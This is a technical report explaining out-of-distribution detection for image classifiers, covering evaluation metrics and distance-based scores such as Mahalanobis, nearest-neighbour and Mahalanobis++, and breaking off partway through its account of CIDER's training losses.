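# Distance-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection: CIDER Compared with Outlier Exposure and Generative Methods

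## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how is a detector graded?

An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, has ten possible answers: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. If it is shown a fox, it will still return one of the ten, probably dog or cat, because it cannot answer "none of these". Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the branch of machine learning that tries to recognise such inputs. A detector gives every input a number and uses it to decide whether to trust the classifier's label. This matters most where a confident wrong label does harm. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives the example of a medical model that keeps issuing confident diagnoses on difficult cases when it should pass them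 to a human.

### In and out of distribution

An input is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the same kinds of data and the same classes as the training set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Most benchmarks use a narrower definition, in which an image is OOD only if it shows a class the classifier never learned. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about forty methods, gives an apple and a mountain as examples for CIFAR-10.

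The narrower test leaves out much of what can change between training and use. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) separates two kinds of change. Semantic shift introduces new categories, as when a system that never learned bicycles encounters one. Covariate shift changes how things look but not their categories, as when the same system has to work at night. One image can show both. Most OOD researchers want a detector to react to semantic shift and ignore covariate shift, because a blurry dog is still a dog and the classifier should be able to handle it. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note exceptions such as medical imaging, where a hospital may want the model to refuse anything that departs from its training data, including blurry images.

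OOD data also vary in how hard they are to detect. Near-OOD data closely resemble the training classes, while far-OOD data clearly do not. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show everyday objects, as near-OOD data. They had to remove 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images whose content overlapped with CIFAR. Their far-OOD sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet's thousand classes cover so much that similarity is no longer a meaningful criterion, so for ImageNet they sorted the test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. The finding that near-OOD data are harder to detect on ImageNet is therefore partly a result of how the sets were chosen.

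### The parts of a classifier

A modern image classifier has an encoder, a deep network that turns the image into a long list of numbers called its embedding, or features. The embedding usually comes from the layer just before the last. The last layer converts the features into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all, so they add up to one.

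The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. It falls as the correct logit increases relative to the others. It has no term that directly compares the features of different images, so the features of images in the same class may end up tightly bunched or loosely spread, as long as the last layer can still separate the classes.

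Supervised contrastive training (SupCon), which Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, works on the embeddings themselves. It adds a projection head, a small network that maps the features to a shorter vector, 128 numbers long in their experiments, which they then scale to length one. All such vectors lie on the surface of a sphere, and only their directions differ. For an image *i* in a training batch, the loss is

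$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the vector for image *i*, $P(i)$ is the set of other batch members of the same class, $A(i)$ is the set of all other batch members, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. The vectors have length one, so $z_i\cdot z_p$ is the cosine of the angle between $z_i$ and $z_p$. The loss is therefore lower when vectors of the same class point in similar directions and vectors of different classes point in different directions. After training, Khosla and colleagues discard the projection head, freeze the encoder and fit a linear classifier on its features.

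SupCon was designed for accuracy, and on ImageNet it beat the best earlier result for the same large network by 0.8 percentage points. Its loss does not account for images from outside the training classes. Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022) proposed CIDER in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* It keeps SupCon's encoder and projection head but changes the loss to help detect such images.

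### From score to decision

Every detector discussed here computes a detection score $S(x)$ and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. In Ming and colleagues' convention, the detector accepts the input as ID if $S(x)\ge\lambda$ and flags it as OOD otherwise. Some papers flip the sign so that a high score means OOD, but the two conventions are equivalent. A common choice of $\lambda$ accepts 95% of ID images.

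The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the logit for class *k*. It is a post-hoc method, meaning that it works on a finished classifier without retraining. Suppose a fox produces a logit of 4 for dog, 3 for cat and 0 for the other eight classes. The MSP is then 0.66, and a threshold of 0.9 would catch it. If the dog logit were 7, the MSP would be 0.975 and the fox would pass as a dog. The exponential turns a moderate change in one logit into near-certainty.

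When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%, so that probability can't be taken at face value as a measure of confidence. But real digits tended to score even higher, and the MSP ranked a digit above a noise image about 90% of the time. The figure was 95% for CIFAR-10 images against photographs of scenes. It was lower when the OOD inputs resembled the training data: 85% for digits against printed characters, and only 61% for newswire against similarly written blog text. A detector can work even if its scores are badly wrong as probabilities, as long as ID inputs mostly rank above OOD ones.

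### AUROC and FPR95

Those percentages are areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen ID input as more in-distribution than a randomly chosen OOD input. *In or Out?* (2023) specifies that ties count as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

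FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, evaluates a detector at a single threshold. In the version that Ming and colleagues report, the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs at that threshold, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs it wrongly accepts, so lower is better.

An invented test with 20 ID and 20 OOD images makes both measures concrete. A higher score means "more likely ID".

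| Score | ID images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.65 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 12 |

There are 400 ways to pair an ID image with an OOD image. Each of the ten ID images at 0.95 outscores 19 OOD images, which makes 190 correct pairs. Each of the nine at 0.65 outscores 16, which adds 144, and the one at 0.35 outscores 12. In total, 346 of the 400 pairs are correct, so the AUROC is 86.5%.

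The highest threshold that accepts 19 of the 20 ID images (95%) is 0.65. Four of the 20 OOD images score 0.65 or higher, so FPR95 is 20%.

Suppose a better detector lowers the scores of three of the forty images, the OOD images at 0.80, to 0.50 and changes nothing else. AUROC rises from 86.5% to 93.25%, while FPR95 drops from 20% to 5%. Large FPR95 gaps between methods are common in this literature, and they are large partly because FPR95 depends only on how many OOD images score above a single threshold.

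Neither number reflects how rare OOD inputs are in use. If the original detector, with its threshold at 0.65, is run on 10,000 images of which 100 are OOD, it catches 80 of the OOD images but also flags 495 of the 9,900 ID images. Only about one in seven flagged images is OOD. Many papers therefore add a third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which depends on the mix of ID and OOD inputs. They also report ID accuracy, since a detector is not useful if it makes the classifier much less accurate.

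### Two meanings of FPR95

The field has never agreed on whether a "true positive" is a correctly identified ID or OOD input. Ming and colleagues treat ID as the positive class, while Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, following the general convention that the positive class is the anomaly to be detected. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the threshold is set to flag 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged by mistake.

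In the table above, catching 19 of the 20 OOD images means flagging everything that scores 0.80 or less. This also flags ten of the 20 ID images, so the same scores give an FPR95 of 50%, compared with 20% under the other convention. AUROC stays at 86.5% because making OOD the positive class also reverses the sign of the score, so correctly ordered pairs stay correctly ordered.

With ID as the positive class, the threshold depends only on ID scores, so an engineer can set it before seeing any OOD inputs. With OOD as the positive class, setting the threshold requires a sample of the OOD data, which nobody has in advance in deployment. This second version measures how often a detector flags ID inputs by mistake when its threshold is set to miss almost no OOD inputs.

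In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) found that earlier papers cite one another but switch between the two definitions without acknowledging it. They report that the original work on outlier exposure (training on real outliers) treats OOD as positive, while the paper on VOS, a method that trains on artificial outliers, treats ID as positive. An FPR95 copied from the outlier-exposure paper therefore can't be compared directly with one from the CIDER paper. The OpenOOD benchmark has also switched definitions. Its first version, presented by Yang, Wang and colleagues in *OpenOOD* (2022), treated ID as positive.

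Two papers from May 2026 still define FPR95 differently. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts OOD inputs mistaken for ID, while *What Information Matters?* (2026) counts ID inputs mistaken for OOD. From here on, FPR95 means the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold keeps 95% of ID inputs, unless labeled otherwise. AUROC is safer for comparing results across papers, at least where the test sets match.

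### What each approach needs for training

This report compares three families of detector on these measures. They differ most in what they need before testing. Distance-based methods measure how far an input's embedding lies from those of the training data. They need only labelled ID images, whether they reuse an already trained classifier or, like CIDER, train the network with their own loss. Outlier exposure also needs a second set of real images, and for a fair test its classes must not appear among the test outliers. Generative methods typically don't need real outliers, but they do need a model of the data, which either assigns each input a probability density or produces synthetic outliers for the classifier to train on.

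## How does a distance in feature space become a detection score?

Distance-based detectors rely on the assumption that a network maps images of familiar classes close to its training images in feature space and other images farther away. To compute a score, a researcher must choose what to measure the distance to and how much weight to give each direction. All the scores in this section are post-hoc.

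### Distance to a class mean

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the score on which most later work builds. They run every training image through the network and collect its features $\phi(x)$. They average the features of each class *c* to get a class mean $\mu_c$. They then compute a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, which records how widely the features spread around their class means and how they vary together:

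$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi(x_i),\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c)(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of training images in class *c* and $N$ is the total. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a new image to class *c*, and the resulting score, are

$$D_c(x)=(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c),\qquad S_{\text{Maha}}(x)=-\min_c D_c(x)$$

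The minus sign makes a high score mean "in-distribution". Only the closest class counts, because an image needs to belong to just one class.

The inverse covariance makes Mahalanobis distance relative to the class's spread in each direction. Suppose an image had only two features, and one class had its mean at (0, 0) and the covariance matrix diag(4, 0.25). The class then has a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is common, while the second is four. If the class is Gaussian (a bell curve in each direction), about 95% of its members have a squared distance below 6, so a threshold of 6 would accept (2, 0) and flag (0, 2).

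Lee and colleagues justify the score by modelling each class as a Gaussian cloud, with the same covariance for all classes. If the classes are equally common, the probability of class *c* under this model is a softmax over $-\tfrac12 D_c(x)$. Multiplying out gives

$$-\tfrac12 D_c(x)=-\tfrac12\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi+\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining terms are linear in the features, as in the last layer of an ordinary classifier. But the distance score includes the first term, which grows as the features move away from the origin. An image far from every class can therefore receive a softmax probability close to one and still get a poor Mahalanobis score.

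Gaussian clouds with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier, but features with quite different shapes can also produce one. As a check, Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class whose mean was nearest in Mahalanobis distance and found that this was about as accurate as the softmax. This shows that the means are well placed, but it is weaker evidence about the shape of the clouds, which determines how far from a mean an image can be before it counts as unusual.

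Their full detector also nudged each input's pixels in the direction that raised the score, scored the input again, and combined scores from many layers using weights fitted on validation samples. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and house numbers as OOD data, the plain score had an FPR95 of 45.5%, compared with 67.5% for the MSP baseline. Adding the nudge reduced it to 7.7%, and combining layers as well reduced it to 3.6%. Müller and Hein (2025) note in *Mahalanobis++* that researchers have since moved to using only the features just before the last layer. The "Mahalanobis" baseline in a recent paper may therefore be much weaker than the detector that made the method famous.

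### Subtracting what every class shares

The plain score often does badly on near-OOD data. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, traced the problem to the way the distance adds up. If one rotates the feature space onto the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, which are directions along which the features are uncorrelated, the distance becomes a simple sum:

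$$D_c(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\ell_j^2}{\sigma_j^2}$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the image's displacement from the class mean along direction *j*, and $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the training features in that direction. For a typical ID image, every direction contributes about 1, whether or not that direction helps tell classes apart.

Ren and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as OOD data. The OOD images were clearly farther out in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the remaining directions the two datasets had similar distances, but those directions contributed much of the total distance, and AUROC was only 75%.

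They reproduced the effect in a simulation with 1,024 features and two classes that differed only in the first feature, where their means were −1 and 1 and the standard deviation was 0.25. They placed the OOD points around −3 and 3 on that feature, eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean. The first feature alone completely separates the OOD points from the two classes, but it adds only about 64 to a total distance that averages 1,024. Random variation in the other features shifts that total by about 45 either way, so the AUROC was 83%.

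Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a second distance:

$$S_{\text{RMD}}(x)=-\min_c\,\bigl(D_c(x)-D_0(x)\bigr)$$

$D_0$ is the Mahalanobis distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features without their labels. In directions where the classes do not differ, $D_c$ and $D_0$ are nearly equal, so subtracting $D_0$ from $D_c$ removes the noise. In the simulation, an OOD point at 3 has a $D_c$ of 64 on the first feature and a $D_0$ of about 8.5, so the subtraction keeps most of the signal. AUROC rose to 100%. The score is in effect a likelihood ratio that measures how much better the features fit the best class than the training data as a whole.

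The gains on real networks were smaller. With networks trained from scratch, AUROC rose from 74.9% to 81.0% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and from 88.5% to 89.7% with the roles reversed. The largest gain, from 53.1% to 69.0%, came on DNA sequences from bacteria that the network had not learned. On that test, the plain score's AUROC had been 66.2% early in training but fell as the classifier became more accurate. The relative score beat MSP by only 0.4 to 2.5 points on the three tests. For a large vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches) fine-tuned on CIFAR, the subtraction lowered AUROC by about one point. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative features.

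The subtraction can also hide evidence that an image is OOD. If an image is unusual along a direction that all classes share, both distances grow by about the same amount, so their difference barely changes. This is most likely to matter for far-OOD data. Müller and Hein's results for ResNet-101, a common convolutional network, fit this explanation. The relative score reduced FPR95 from 73.1% to 62.8% on near-OOD data but raised it from 27.7% to 50.8% on far-OOD data. The far-OOD results of most of their other networks changed much less.

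An alternative is to adjust the covariance matrix. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that this raised the plain score's average AUROC on four near-OOD tests from 68.8% to 79.8% and also improved the relative score.

### Distance to the nearest training images

One can also drop the Gaussian model and compare a new image directly with the training images. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, do this in three steps. They scale every feature vector to length one, $z=\phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$, and store the vectors of all training images. They sort the stored vectors by their distance from the new image's vector. The score is the negative distance to the *k*-th closest:

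$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x)=-\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert$$

When *k* = 1, a single odd training image is enough to make a similar OOD image look familiar. Raising *k* to 50 means an image must have 50 training images nearby to look familiar. But if *k* is larger than the number of images in a class, the *k* nearest neighbours must include images from other classes. Using validation data, Sun and colleagues chose 50 for CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, and 200 for CIFAR-100, which has 500.

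Because the vectors have length one, this distance depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\lVert z-z'\rVert^2=2-2\cos\theta$$

Ranking training images by distance is therefore the same as ranking them by cosine similarity. Simpler cosine scores keep one representative direction per class, such as the class mean, and use the largest cosine as the score. This takes far less storage, but one direction represents a class poorly when its images form several separate groups.

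Sun and colleagues motivate their method with a statistical test of normality, which the features of every CIFAR-10 class failed. With thousands of images per class, such a test can detect even slight departures from a Gaussian, so failing it does not reveal how much the Mahalanobis score suffers. Their direct comparison is more informative. On the same CIFAR-10 network, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 29.2% over five OOD sets, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis. (When the features come from supervised contrastive training, the two scores go by the names KNN+ and SSD+.)

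The average obscures large differences between datasets, and neither distance measure was better on all of them, even for the same network. On house numbers, Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 9.2%, compared with 28.0% for nearest-neighbour distance. On photographs of scenes, the figures were 83.5% and 47.8%.

The nearest-neighbour score works for classes of any shape, but it uses one threshold for the whole feature space. If a network packs trucks tightly and spreads birds widely, an image of an unusual bird may be farther from its 50th neighbour than an OOD image near the trucks. The score also gives every direction the same weight, so a displacement of four standard deviations in a narrow direction counts no more than an equally long displacement in a wide one.

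### The length of the feature vector

Sun and colleagues discard the length of the features, but the original Mahalanobis score keeps it. Müller and Hein investigated whether keeping the length explains why the score works very well on some networks and poorly on others of similar accuracy.

Müller and Hein first tested the assumption that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution. The squared length of a vector with 1,024 features is a sum of 1,024 terms, and under the fitted Gaussians their random variation largely averages out. Feature vectors from one class should therefore have almost the same length, close to $\sqrt{\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$, where $\mu_c$ is the class mean and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of the variances. They drew samples from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B, a transformer trained on ImageNet, and compared them with the network's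 real features. The real lengths varied much more, both within classes and between them. Plots of individual directions also showed far more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce.

They then tested whether the classes share a covariance by measuring how far each class's variance departs from the common one, averaged over all directions. The deviation was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for a vision transformer on which the Mahalanobis score was already known to work well.

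One experiment tested whether feature length affects detection by multiplying the features of OOD images by a constant and leaving those of ID images unchanged. The detector caught every OOD image when the length was doubled, but accepted all of them as ID at about half the original length. It even accepted them when the constant was zero, which gave every OOD image the same all-zero feature vector.

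The sum over directions explains how this can happen. The average squared distance of the training images from their own class means equals the number of features, here 1,024. Typical ID images therefore lie in a shell far from the class mean, and the threshold must be large enough to include them. If a class mean is close enough to the origin, the threshold also includes the origin. Any image with a short feature vector is then accepted as ID, whatever the vector's direction.

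Blank images often have such short vectors because they activate little in the network. This explains why the Mahalanobis score does poorly on some easy tests. *In or Out?* introduced 17 such tests, made of synthetic images such as noise and plain colours, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted more than 10% of its images. The plain Mahalanobis score failed ten of the 17 with SwinV2-B and 14 with a vision transformer pretrained on captioned images.

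Müller and Hein's fix, Mahalanobis++, scales every feature vector to length one. They compute the class means and covariance from the scaled training features and scale each new image's features the same way. With this change, SwinV2-B and the captioned-image network passed all 17 tests, and SwinV2-B's variance deviation fell from 0.26 to 0.12.

The comparison of scores covers 44 publicly available ImageNet networks, with results averaged over five OOD sets. The table gives FPR95 in per cent for the overall average and for selected networks.

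| Network | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 networks | 42.5 | 34.9 | 48.9 |
| ResNet-50 trained with SupCon | 95.5 | 44.5 | 47.0 |
| SwinV2-B | 41.6 | 26.7 | 40.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5 | 52.0 | 67.8 |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 25.7 | 28.3 | 54.3 |
| ViT-L/16, augreg | 21.0 | 23.9 | 50.6 |

Scaling helped 41 of the 44 networks, and the last three rows show the exceptions. Two are vision transformers trained with "augreg", a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation. Their feature lengths already varied little, so scaling had little to correct. The architecture does not seem to be the reason, because scaling reduced FPR95 from 54.2% to 38.2% for a version that started from the same kind of pretrained network but used different fine-tuning settings.

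The results for the ordinary ResNet-50 are harder to explain. Scaling improved its FPR95 on near-OOD data from 75.5% to 65.4% but worsened it on far-OOD data from 32.2% to 43.0%. For this network, the feature vector's length apparently helps detect images that look nothing like the training data.

Scaled features all lie on a sphere, so they cannot be exactly Gaussian. The improved fit to a Gaussian is therefore weaker evidence for Müller and Hein's explanation than the multiplication experiment, in which changing only the features' length changed detection. Many OOD test sets contain some images of ID classes. On NINCO, a set checked to exclude them, scaling reduced average FPR95 even more, from 53.8% to 42.9%.

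Mahalanobis++ beat nearest neighbours on all 44 networks. Both scores discard the length of the feature vector, so length cannot explain the gap. The covariance matrix probably does, because it scales distance separately in each direction. Even the plain Mahalanobis score did better on average than nearest neighbours, the opposite of Sun and colleagues' result on CIFAR-10. The ranking of these scores on one network is a poor guide to their ranking on another.

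Scaling also improved the relative Mahalanobis distance, lowering its average FPR95 from 41.8% to 38.9%, but it still performed worse than Mahalanobis++. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on the scaled version by using the distances to all classes. ID images tend to have one distance that is much smaller than the rest, and the smallest distance alone does not capture that contrast.

### Fewer directions, combined scores and boxes

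*ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) modifies these scores because the inverse covariance can give too much weight to directions with little variance. A large general-purpose network may hardly use some of its features on a particular task. The variance in those directions is then close to zero, and dividing by it turns small fluctuations into large distances. *ReMaD* keeps only the directions with the largest variance, enough to account for 99% of the total, or 95% if the variance is spread over many directions.

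ReMaD was tested on three CLIP-type networks, pretrained on captioned images, without further training. The ID data were ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and microscope images of breast-cancer cells. ReMaD beat both ordinary distance and plain Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. The gains were largest on ImageNet, where AUROC on far-OOD data rose by five to eight points. Elsewhere they were mostly a point or less.

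Removing a direction can hide an outlier that is unusual only along that direction. In the two-feature example, dropping the second direction would change the squared distance of (0, 2) from 16 to 0. Ren and colleagues had also tried keeping only the directions in which the features vary most. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the best possible cut-off for which directions to keep gave an AUROC of 79.7%, slightly below the 81.1% of their relative distance, which needs no such cut-off.

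Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, add a nearest-neighbour score and a Mahalanobis score together. Leaving out a constant that does not affect the ranking, their score is

$$S(x)=-\sqrt{n}\,\log r_k(x)-\tfrac12 D_M(x)^2$$

Here $r_k$ is the distance to the *k*-th neighbour, *n* is the number of features and $D_M$ is a Mahalanobis distance to a single mean for all classes. The first part uses the scaled features from just before the last layer, while the second uses the smallest and largest values that enter each activation layer in the network, which restores some information about magnitude. Rajasekaran and colleagues also add a constant to every variance so that directions with little variance cannot dominate the distance. In the two-feature example, adding 1 to each variance would change the squared distances from 1 and 16 to 0.8 and 3.2.

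With CIFAR-100 as the training set, COMBOOD had a higher AUROC than nearest neighbours alone on far-OOD data (85.9% compared with 82.4%) but a lower one on near-OOD data (78.8% compared with 80.2%). The Mahalanobis score alone reached only 70.8% on near-OOD data, and COMBOOD adds it to the nearest-neighbour score without weights that could reduce its influence. Rajasekaran and colleagues list this fixed combination as a limitation.

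*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) uses boxes instead of means or neighbours. The method divides the training images of each class into clusters and records the smallest and largest value of every feature in each cluster, which define that cluster's box. A new image's score is either the number of features that fall outside the best-fitting box of its predicted class or the total amount by which they fall outside it. A box treats each feature separately, so it can include corners where no training image lies. Using many small clusters keeps those corners small.

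A second version averages the box scores over all classes, weighted by the classifier's softmax probabilities. On ImageNet, when it counted features outside the box, it reached an AUROC of 78.6% on near-OOD data and 95.1% on far-OOD data, compared with 77.0% and 86.4% for the relative Mahalanobis distance and 71.1% and 90.2% for nearest neighbours. Without the softmax weighting, the box score reached 75.5% and 91.8%. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, the best box score and the two older methods all reached about 80%.

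Like COMBOOD, the boxes draw on earlier layers of the network. Yahiaoui and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100, using the last four layers instead of the final features alone raised far-OOD AUROC from 83.5% to 89.9% but lowered near-OOD AUROC from 79.6% to 76.2%. Early layers respond to colours, edges and textures, which differ much more between photographs and handwritten digits than between two sets of everyday objects.

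The main comparisons in these three papers do not include Mahalanobis++, so they show that the scores of 2018 to 2022 can be improved, but not that boxes, combined scores or fewer directions work better than simply scaling the features first. Distances also have no clear lead over other post-hoc methods. In Yahiaoui and colleagues' ImageNet tests, SCALE, which rescales the network's internal activations, beat every distance score on both near-OOD and far-OOD data.

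### What a detector has to store and search

The Mahalanobis detector summarises the training set with one mean for each of the *C* classes and a single *d*-by-*d* matrix, where *d* is the number of features. It stores $Cd+d^2$ numbers, regardless of how many training images there are. The relative version adds one more mean and matrix. A nearest-neighbour detector stores a feature vector for each of the *N* training images, or $Nd$ numbers.

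ImageNet has 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images. With a network that has 1,024 features, the Mahalanobis method stores about 2.1 million numbers, or 8 megabytes at four bytes each, while nearest neighbours stores 1.3 billion, or just over 5 gigabytes. ReMaD's networks have 512 to 768 features, and Bolluyt and Comaniciu report 2 to 6 megabytes per dataset. They point out that one network could therefore serve many tasks, with a small file for each.

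The number of multiplications per image follows the same pattern. A Mahalanobis detector can transform the class means in advance, so each new image needs about $d^2$ multiplications for its own transformation and $Cd$ for comparison with the class means. An exhaustive search for neighbours needs about $Nd$, roughly 600 times as many in the ImageNet example. Approximate search avoids most of these comparisons. Sun and colleagues cite implementations that search billions of images in milliseconds, although their own experiments used an exhaustive index. They also note that their method avoids inverting a covariance matrix, a step that can be numerically unstable when some variances are close to zero.

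COMBOOD needs the full set of stored vectors for its nearest-neighbour part, plus a small matrix. Boxes need an intermediate amount of storage. Yahiaoui and colleagues set the number of clusters per class to about the square root of the number of images in that class, which for CIFAR-10 gives about 70 clusters per class and 700 in total. Each cluster has a lower and an upper limit, so the detector stores 1,400 vectors where nearest neighbours would store 50,000, although each vector is longer because it covers several layers. Boxes are also easy to update, since a new training image can only widen the limits of its cluster. But this means a single mislabelled image can stretch a box far beyond the rest of its class.

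## What does CIDER do to class embeddings?

A distance score can only be as good as the embeddings it measures, so another way to improve detection is to train the network to produce embeddings that suit distance scoring. SSD+ and KNN+ only partly do this, because they replace cross-entropy with SupCon but leave the SupCon loss unchanged. After training, SSD+ (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) uses the Mahalanobis distance, while KNN+ uses Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour distance.

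Ming and colleagues argued that SupCon leaves the classes too close together. In their SupCon network for CIFAR-10, the average angle between two class directions was 75.5 degrees, although ten classes can all be 96.4 degrees apart. A fox image whose embedding falls between cat and dog is then not very far from either. CIDER's loss (the name comes from "compactness and dispersion") directly pushes the classes apart. CIDER uses the same learning rate, batch size and temperature as SSD+, and usually the same detection score as KNN+, so a comparison with KNN+ mainly measures the effect of the new loss.

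### A probability model for directions

Since embeddings of length one cannot be Gaussian, Ming and colleagues start from the von Mises-Fisher distribution, which plays the same role for directions. Its density for class *c* is

$$p(z\mid c)=Z_d(\kappa)\exp(\kappa\,\mu_c\cdot z)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the prototype of class *c*, a unit vector in the class's typical direction. The constant $Z_d(\kappa)$ makes the density integrate to one in *d* dimensions. The density depends only on the angle between *z* and the prototype, and the concentration $\kappa$ controls how quickly it falls as that angle grows. At $\kappa=0$ every direction is equally likely.

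Restricting a round Gaussian to the unit sphere gives a von Mises-Fisher distribution. A round Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ has a density proportional to $\exp(-\lVert z-\mu\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$. If $z$ and $\mu$ are unit vectors separated by an angle $\theta$, the squared distance is $2-2\cos\theta$, so the density is proportional to $\exp(\cos\theta/\sigma^2)$, which is a von Mises-Fisher density with $\kappa=1/\sigma^2$.

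If the classes are equally common and share the same $\kappa$, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each class. The constants cancel, leaving a softmax over cosines:

$$P(c\mid z)=\frac{\exp(\mu_c\cdot z/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\mu_j\cdot z/\tau)},\qquad \tau=\frac{1}{\kappa}$$

CIDER uses a temperature $\tau$ of 0.1. If an image's embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the dog prototype, 0.6 with the cat prototype and 0 with the other eight, CIDER assigns a 95% probability to dog.

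Ming and colleagues present this explicit model as an advantage over SSD+, but it explains the loss better than it describes the trained embeddings. A temperature of 0.1 means $\kappa=10$. In CIDER's 128 dimensions, vectors drawn from that distribution would average about 85 degrees from their prototype, hardly closer than random directions. Ming and colleagues measured an angle of about 21 degrees for the trained embeddings, which would require a $\kappa$ near 900. The mismatch is possible because training maximises the probability of the correct class, $P(c\mid z)$, rather than the density of the embeddings.

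### The two losses

The compactness loss is the average negative logarithm of the correct class's probability:

$$L_{\text{comp}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot\mu_{c(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(z_i\cdot\mu_j/\tau)}$$

where $c(i)$ is the class of image *i*. The loss falls when an embedding turns towards its own prototype or away from the others, so it also separates the classes to some extent. But it becomes tiny well before they are as far apart as they could be. Suppose ten prototypes are 75.5 degrees apart, as with SupCon, and an image lies 22 degrees from its own without leaning towards any other. The correct class already has a probability of about 99%, and the image's loss is about 0.009. Moving the prototypes farther apart can hardly reduce it.

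The dispersion loss therefore acts on the prototypes alone:

$$L_{\text{dis}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\log\left(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\exp(\mu_i\cdot\mu_j/\tau)\right)$$

If every pair of prototypes has the same cosine, the logarithm cancels the exponential and the dispersion loss is that cosine divided by $\tau$, or ten times the cosine at a temperature of 0.1. The loss is 2.50 at 75.5 degrees, 0.43 at 87.5 degrees and −1.11 at the maximum of 96.4 degrees. Widening the angle from 75.5 to 87.5 degrees lowers the dispersion loss by about two but barely changes the compactness loss.

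When the prototypes are unevenly spaced, the closest pairs dominate the loss. Suppose the cat prototype has a cosine of 0.7 with dog, an angle of about 46 degrees, and 0 with the other eight classes. Its average cosine is 0.08, but its term in the loss is 4.8, and more than 99% of that term's gradient acts on the angle between cat and dog. This helps near-OOD detection, since a fox is more likely to fall between cat and dog than between cat and truck.

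The full loss is a weighted sum:

$$L_{\text{CIDER}}=L_{\text{dis}}+\lambda_c L_{\text{comp}}$$

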